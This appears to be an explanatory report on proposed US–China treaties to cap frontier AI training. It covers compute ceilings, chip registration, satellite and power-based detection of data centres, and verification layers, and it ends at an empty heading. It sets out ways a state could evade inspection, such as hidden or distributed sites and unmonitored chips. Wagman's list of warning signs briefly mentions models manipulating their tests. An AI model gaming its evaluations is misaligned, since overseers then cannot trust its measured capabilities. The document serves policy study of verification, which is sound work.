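A national regulator cannot search a data centre in another country, so a limit that held in both the United States and China would need an agreement between them. The fullest draft of one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published in November 2025. Its 15 articles are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone would probably gain only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, so they want nearly every country to join, under American and Chinese leadership.

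### The ceiling on training

The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval and only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with a few exceptions |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Ban |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low, at a hundredth of the threshold for California's SB 53. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach it in under three hours. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can tell in advance how much compute a dangerous model would need. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, requiring the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

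Companies could keep selling access to their existing models but could not improve them much. To train a new model between the two thresholds, a developer would have to show officials all its code and data and estimate the compute the run would use. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing, so a French university with a medium-sized project would need both countries' consent. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

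### Declaring and centralising chips

The draft's rules on hardware cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every such cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are.

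The cut-off is so low because small clusters can do a lot if they run for long enough. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and 1,000 could do it in 12 days. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic. According to a forecast in an appendix to the draft, governments would register clusters of 100 chips by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Sales of chip-making machines would need American and Chinese consent, even between members, because a country could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

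### Limits on research

Better training methods would make the ceiling steadily less effective. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a given model. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years could produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, over three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

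The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites, which would be harder to monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

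To enforce these rules, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Monitoring that many people is feasible, but Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without being noticed.

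An American research ban would also face a constitutional challenge. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech.

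Of the two leading members, the United States would lose its lead in AI models as other countries caught up to the treaty's ceiling. China might have to accept a lasting disadvantage in chips if the ban on chip research covered techniques that were new only to Chinese manufacturers.

### Who decides, and what follows a breach

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, acting only by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections. In an emergency, this body could tighten the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

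The consensus rule creates a serious weakness. A member that suspected a hidden data centre could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council could not order the inspection unless both superpowers agreed, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under their draft, the other side would at least learn something from a refusal, and inspectors would still be present at the declared sites.

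A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions, but again only by consensus. If these measures failed, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions" without the council's permission. These range from cyber sabotage to the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a large enough training run could itself be grounds for an attack.

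Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that crippling America's AI infrastructure would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, and that America's nuclear arsenal may do much to discourage such an attack. Much the same is true of China. The threat of force is therefore more credible against smaller countries than between the treaty's two leading members. If one of those two broke the treaty, the other's main penalty would be to resume its own AI training.

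### Warning signs instead of a ceiling

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks that governments should not try to negotiate a permanent speed limit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on what each side will do when one appears. Her examples include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
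- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that leave humans less able to see what AI systems are doing.

If signs showed that a dangerous capability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both sides would slow or pause specified steps before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that complying is the better strategy.

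This design would be easier to accept than the Scher draft, because neither government would give up anything until a warning sign appeared. It also requires no agreement on censorship, surveillance or military AI, only a shared wish to avoid catastrophe. But it postpones the hardest argument, over whether "sharp progress" has occurred, until the danger may already be present. That is a matter of judgement, unlike a numerical compute threshold, and the side with more to lose from a pause would have a strong reason to dispute it. Even with deep access to Anthropic, METR's reviewers could conclude only that its models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. American and Chinese officials would have to settle such a question about each other's laboratories.

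Negotiators could reduce this problem by attaching a number to each sign. A rise in compute is the easiest to define, and the two governments could also agree on a fixed set of tests for hacking ability. Each number would make the pact easier to enforce, but also more like the ceilings Wagman hopes to avoid.

### How the limits would loosen

A temporary ceiling needs a rule for raising it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke looked for such rules in earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none named a condition that would end the treaty. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. He then compared possible conditions for an AI treaty, assuming that China and the members of NATO had agreed to cap training compute. The table gives his ratings for four of these conditions.

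| Condition for raising the ceiling | Accuracy as a measure of the danger | Ease of verification | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can spend the waiting time preparing to race |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Opponents of AI could cause incidents on purpose |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
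| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts disagree about how much is enough |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favours progress in safety and preparedness, but he also shows that measures of progress can mislead. In one experiment, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its ceiling too early.

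Finke would postpone writing the conditions because nobody can yet write good ones. His treaty would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume racing could therefore reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to end. The Scher draft, by contrast, has no end date, and its ceiling stays in place until both superpowers agree to change it.

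### Leaving early

Finke would let a member withdraw because of "extraordinary events" if it gave four months' notice. He bases that figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the limit before that country caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could resume training at about the time the other country was ready to start.

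Most of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites require longer notice than four months, which is at the 28th percentile. His reasoning also depends on a high ceiling, roughly what one American data centre now contributes to a frontier run. Under the Scher ceiling, the newcomer would not need a new data centre, because 1,000 H100s in an existing building would be enough. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

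Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving the treaty, because they put more weight on protecting the countries that stay than the one that leaves, which a shorter period would favour. During that time, the departing country would have to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this voluntarily. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

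Scher and colleagues therefore mention some stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or they could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member withdrew. Either arrangement would make leaving the treaty much less attractive. But a government might fear that its rival would use the switch as a weapon in an unrelated crisis.

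### The diplomacy of 2026

None of the main diplomatic initiatives of 2026 limits the training of AI models.

| Initiative | Limits development? | Binds anyone? | Provides for checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | No | No | No |
| Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen, November | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
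| UN decision on autonomous weapons, 21 November | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Content still open | No | Proposes independent oversight |
| Britain's Manchester Compact, 30 November | Not in the outline | No, only a proposal | Proposes independent checks |

The most important talks are between the United States and China. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the US government announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and AI must stay under human control.

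Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

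Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China are the two countries whose signatures matter most.

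Britain has a better chance of involving both superpowers because in 2027 it will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes them. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Andy Burnham will use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In September the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, issued a joint statement on AI that supported pro-innovation policy and workforce development, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). A compact that slowed the industry would be much harder to negotiate than a statement promoting growth.

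António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has asked for more than Burnham has, and sooner. According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), he wants countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He cannot make them do so. A UN process would also have to overcome the US-China rivalry that Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes. In July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China.

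The decision on autonomous weapons comes closest to traditional arms control. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, and experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The rules could matter greatly to soldiers and civilians in wartime, but they would not slow the training of frontier models. If talks on a training treaty moved as slowly, AI could change beyond recognition before they produced one.

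### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan classes the US–China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. They could still reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Both countries worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, and in 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of those decisions.

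Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution want the two governments to limit themselves for now to a practical, technical exchange about reducing risks, which they consider more realistic than seeking formal agreements, according to a summary by PYMNTS. Scher and colleagues propose a similar start but would continue to a treaty. In the first stage of their plan, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them only in the third stage.

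The incident channel is part of the second stage, but that stage's yearly reports and notices of training runs are still missing. Advance notice of large runs would be a sensible next step because it would impose no limits and would let each side check the other's declarations against what it could observe.

The Cold War offers mixed evidence on how quickly confidence-building leads to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August. They did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972. People who expect superintelligence within a few years would consider a nine-year wait far too long.

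### Does arms control suit AI at all?

In a volume by Kreps and colleagues, commissioned by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania and the RAND Corporation, the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the case in most detail. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. They argue that inspectors trying to tell these uses apart would learn so many other secrets that neither side would let them in. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could visit a power plant without learning much about the host's conventional forces.

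This argument, like Dodge and Hochberg's objection to verification, is weaker against a ceiling on all large training runs than against a ban on military AI alone. But the Scher draft would let inspectors do much more than count compute. They could read training code and data and ask for copies of the finished model, the kind of access Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse.

Vaynman and Volpe also believe that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. They cite the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek despite American export controls. But the supply of advanced chips does seem to have choke points. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. DeepSeek trained good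 models with restricted access to chips, which doesn't show that a country can do without them. The choke points would weaken if China learned to make competitive chips in large numbers, or if researchers found ways to train frontier models with far fewer.

Instead of a treaty, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might run military systems on separate networks and hardware, or build in technical markers that inspectors could recognise. They compare this with long-range rockets. American and Soviet missiles and space launchers once looked similar, but became easy to tell apart when the armed forces put their missiles in underground silos while the space agencies kept launching from above ground. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets.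 The cartel could make later limits on weapons easier to check, but it would not slow AI development, because members could train models of any size as long as they labelled the military ones.

Two other papers in the volume bear on whether slowing down would be wise. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race could therefore be more stable. If so, a treaty that slowed development without inspections might prolong the danger, whereas inspections would reduce the uncertainty. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country disarm a nuclear power in a first strike. If he is right, a treaty would be less risky to sign, because a government whose rival cheated would still have its nuclear deterrent.

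The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home if it wished. But a treaty could commit the Chinese government to slowing its own developers, which no American law can do. Chatham House's claim that Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes is harder to answer, and it rules out the Scher draft as written. A simpler treaty that capped compute without requiring approval of individual training runs would need much less of this access.

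## What could treaty inspectors detect?

An agreement to cap training runs needs a way to detect when a member exceeds the cap. Koonin doubts that there is one. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants, reactors and tests, which satellites, seismometers and air samples can reveal. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. AI leaves nothing comparable, he argues, because training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast, and "a credit card and a cloud account" are enough to start. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, disagrees. It treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier models need it and large amounts of it are detectable.

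Which view is closer to the truth depends mostly on the size of the run.

### How big is a forbidden training run?

At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, network equipment and cooling, so the whole site draws about 40 megawatts, as much as 33,000 American homes.

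*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed international ceilings, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to a run of each size.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | Ceiling in two of the proposals |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | Threshold for California's SB 53 |
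| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Threshold for the EU's strictest duties, and one proposed ceiling |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | Ceiling in the Scher draft |

A lower ceiling keeps developers further from dangerous capabilities, but it is harder to police. A state would need only a hundredth of the chips and power to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP as to exceed 10²⁶ in the same time. It could also reduce the chips and power it needs by training more slowly. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over two years takes about 4,000 chips and 5.5 megawatts.

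Koonin's example is near the difficult end of the table. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), which would take 1,800 H100s 100 days. Satellites would not detect that run, but it would cost nearly $9 million at $2 per chip per hour, and the cloud company would certainly know about it.

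Newer chips shrink all these figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, or tenfold in five years. Chips five years newer than the H100 could do the 40-megawatt run with about 4 megawatts. A treaty therefore has to count chips by their computing power, since a limit on their number would allow more computing power with each generation.

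### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside. The next table shows how these outward signs fade as a site shrinks, and how long each site would need for a forbidden run. (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that chips run at peak speed, which makes the times two and a half times shorter.)

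| H100s on site | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Huge halls, substations, rows of cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 10 months | Cooling towers on an oddly small building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 10 months | 79 years | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

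Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts. A data centre that size can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building looks suspicious. They base this limit largely on a single test, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

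Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a large country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that commercial images are much better for monitoring construction than for finding unknown sites. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The results are less precise for working sites. Analysts used the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus in Memphis to estimate its power at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

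Epoch AI's *Data Centers* combines such images with building permits and other public records. By November 2025 it covered about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, and most of their owners weren't trying to hide them.

If the host country's utilities handed over their electricity records, inspectors could use them to look for data centres. A data centre uses almost the same amount of power day and night, unlike an office or a school. But so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A data centre with its own gas turbines might not appear in the utility's records.

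A state could also conceal a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an unusual option, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It would need 75 to 100 steel capsules spread over up to nine hectares. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse the heat before satellites could measure it at the surface. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the hum of the transformers, usually inside the host's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make much the same noise.

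The builders of an undersea data center would be easier to catch, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other states can track them. Repairs would also require ships, and they would be frequent. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the run about every three hours. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption every half hour, and many of these would need somebody to reseat a plug or clean a cable. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where technicians can come and go.

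Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. So Koonin is too pessimistic about the largest data centres but roughly right about smaller ones, if inspectors search only from outside.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because few companies can make the chips and a single training run can be split across many small data centres. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record every new chip and follow it to a declared site. A secret factory for advanced chips would be far harder to build and hide than a secret data centre.

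Inspectors would have trouble accounting for older chips. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Another 1.1 million are in China, with no named owner, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million untraced. If those were all as powerful as H100s, they could support 34 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of them probably belong to many unconnected businesses, so a million is an upper limit on the number a cheat might have collected.

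Once a state has declared its chips, checking them is fairly simple. Inspectors visit, compare serial numbers with the register and leave cameras behind. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Governments could start such inspections immediately, but inspectors would learn only where the chips are.

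Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 750 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could have another machine reply from the declared site while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think the security of current chips would probably not withstand a determined state.

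Someone evading the treaty might instead split a training run across many small sites. The cut-off in the Scher draft is 16 H100s, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take about 19 clusters just small enough to avoid registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods makes it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret. MIRI also published the Scher draft, which the paper defends. Still, 19 sites require more purchases, technicians and data traffic than one, and each adds to the chance of a mistake.

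### What the declared chips are doing

An inspector cannot tell from a chip's location whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining chip tracking with six layers of checks on how the chips are used.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
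| Security features built into chips | Programs that differ from the declared ones | Work on chips whose security the host has broken | Years of development, perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Work at sites that have no taps | Early pilots |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the declared work needs | Amounts within the margin of error | Unsolved technical problems |
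| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Projects with few and loyal staff | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | People who lie well | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret purchases, private messages | Well-kept secrets | Already in use |

The first layer would give the most detail, because a chip could produce an attestation, a signed record of the program and data behind each result. But the host has physical control of the chip and can attack it for years. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the security technology that attestation relies on, and manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many AI chips.

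Network taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers can add some versions to existing data centres. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps record enough to identify each pass of data through a model and tie it to a particular chip and time. A second computer that the inspectors trust then repeats a sample of the work. If the results do not match, the declaration was false. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a similar record of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. It does not cover how to decide whether the recorded work was legal or how to find clusters that nobody declared. The recordings would contain trade and military secrets, so engineers are trying to check them without exposing their contents.

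Inspectors can use power meters for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They estimate how much work a site's chips did in a month, subtract the work they have checked and see whether the remainder is big enough for a breach. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their time. The missing 5 per cent comes to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month. A cheat would need 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP that way, but only two months to reach 10²⁴. The same meters and staff could therefore enforce a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP with confidence, but would be nearly useless for enforcing one of 10²⁴.

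Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about a cruder measure, a limit on how fast data can move between groups of chips. In ordinary training, these groups must constantly exchange updates to the whole model, while a chatbot only has to send out text. At 10 megabytes a second, it would take about 28 hours to send an update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, but a fraction of a second to send the text of a long answer. Inspectors could enforce this limit without reading any code. But developers are working on training methods that need less communication, and the limit would also interfere with legitimate services that produce video.

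None of this equipment is ready for a treaty. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. A 2026 workshop to plan such technology drew about 40 people, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods in their survey to need years of research, though they think governments could often use physical inspections in the meantime.

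### Do six layers add up?

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will look for the weakest part of the system. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false declaration, a 90 per cent chance of spotting secret work at a declared site and a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden site. The cheater will build a hidden site, so the system is only 40 per cent effective, however good the taps are. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as ceilings fall, but they find that existing proposals focus more on sites inspectors already know about.

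Several methods aimed at the same weakness reinforce each other. Three independent methods that each had a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden site would together have a 78 per cent chance. But the methods that rely on people are not fully independent, because a government that screens its staff, watches them and keeps them from travelling makes whistleblowers, informants and honest interviewees all harder to find.

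A hidden project is also more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. They would include chip dealers and cooling technicians as well as researchers. If 500 people knew, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of revealing the project to the other side, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be 92 per cent. With 50 people, it would be 22 per cent. Such calculations may sometimes be too optimistic. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments did not understand its scale until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, well over a decade after it began.

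Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which fits a ceiling of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The Scher ceiling could be broken with only 290 chips, so the Scher draft relies much more on registering chips, restricting research and ordinary espionage.

### How thresholds decay

Better training methods shrink the site that a cheat needs to train a given model. RAND estimates that the compute needed to match a given language model halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a quarter as much in 16 months, and the site needed to train it on H100s would shrink from 40 megawatts to 10, roughly the smallest that satellites can detect. After four and a half years, the model would take only 10²⁴ FLOP and a 0.4-megawatt site. With chips that were also four and a half years newer,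 the site would need only about 50 kilowatts, the output of one fast charger for electric cars.

A treaty could lower its ceiling to keep pace, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to keep any particular capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the newest capabilities, so that governments have time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

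### Capability gained without a large training run

Of the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the Scher draft sets a numerical limit on further training of an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of only 29 H100s, drawing 40 kilowatts, could reach that limit in 100 days.

Reinforcement learning is especially hard to police because most of its computing consists of running the model on practice tasks, which resembles serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer might exploit this by generating the practice attempts on the 95 per cent of its chips that inspectors monitor and calculating the weight changes on the 5 per cent they have not found. The developer would still have to load each new version of the model onto the monitored chips. A strict limit on data traffic would slow this, and inspectors who took repeated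 samples might find that the model producing the answers was not the declared one.

A model can often do better without further training if it has more computing time for each question, or if many copies work together. A cap on training would not cover these gains, because the weights stay the same. Governments could limit them only by monitoring how developers run their models, and Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors would first have to know where every copy was. They suggest keeping the weights inside a few highly secure data centres and watching those centres closely.

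### When detection comes too late

Nuclear inspectors try to detect stolen material before the thief can turn it into a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, because making a bomb from it takes roughly that long. A trained AI model needs no conversion, so its owner can use it as soon as training ends.

Inspectors therefore have to act during the run, and they have little time if the ceiling is low. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP well within the 24 hours that the Scher draft gives a host to admit inspectors. The same site would need 29 days for 10²⁶ FLOP, which is long enough for a suspicious power reading to lead to an inspection and an order to stop.

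After a breach, the other members could seize the chips and destroy every copy of the weights they found. They could never prove they had found them all, because even a model with a trillion weights can fit on a portable drive. Discovering the breach would still trigger whatever penalties the treaty provided. The violator would also need many chips to run a remaining copy on a large scale, and using them might reveal other sites.

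Several of the proposed methods could stop a run before it produced any weights. Chips could be built to work only with a regularly renewed licence, though this requires secure hardware that does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a simpler fallback for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, which is to switch them off and keep checking that they stay off. Governments could do that with today's technology, but hospitals, companies and laboratories would also lose the use of those chips.

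## Why does secrecy make agreement between rivals harder?

Most ways of catching a forbidden training run work much better with the host's cooperation. But a government that lets a rival's inspectors into its data centres also shows them things unrelated to the treaty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. They ask why states pay for arms races when they could agree on the same balance of power and save the money. The usual answer is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by admitting enough inspectors, and they try to explain why states so often refuse to admit them.

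### The temptation to cheat

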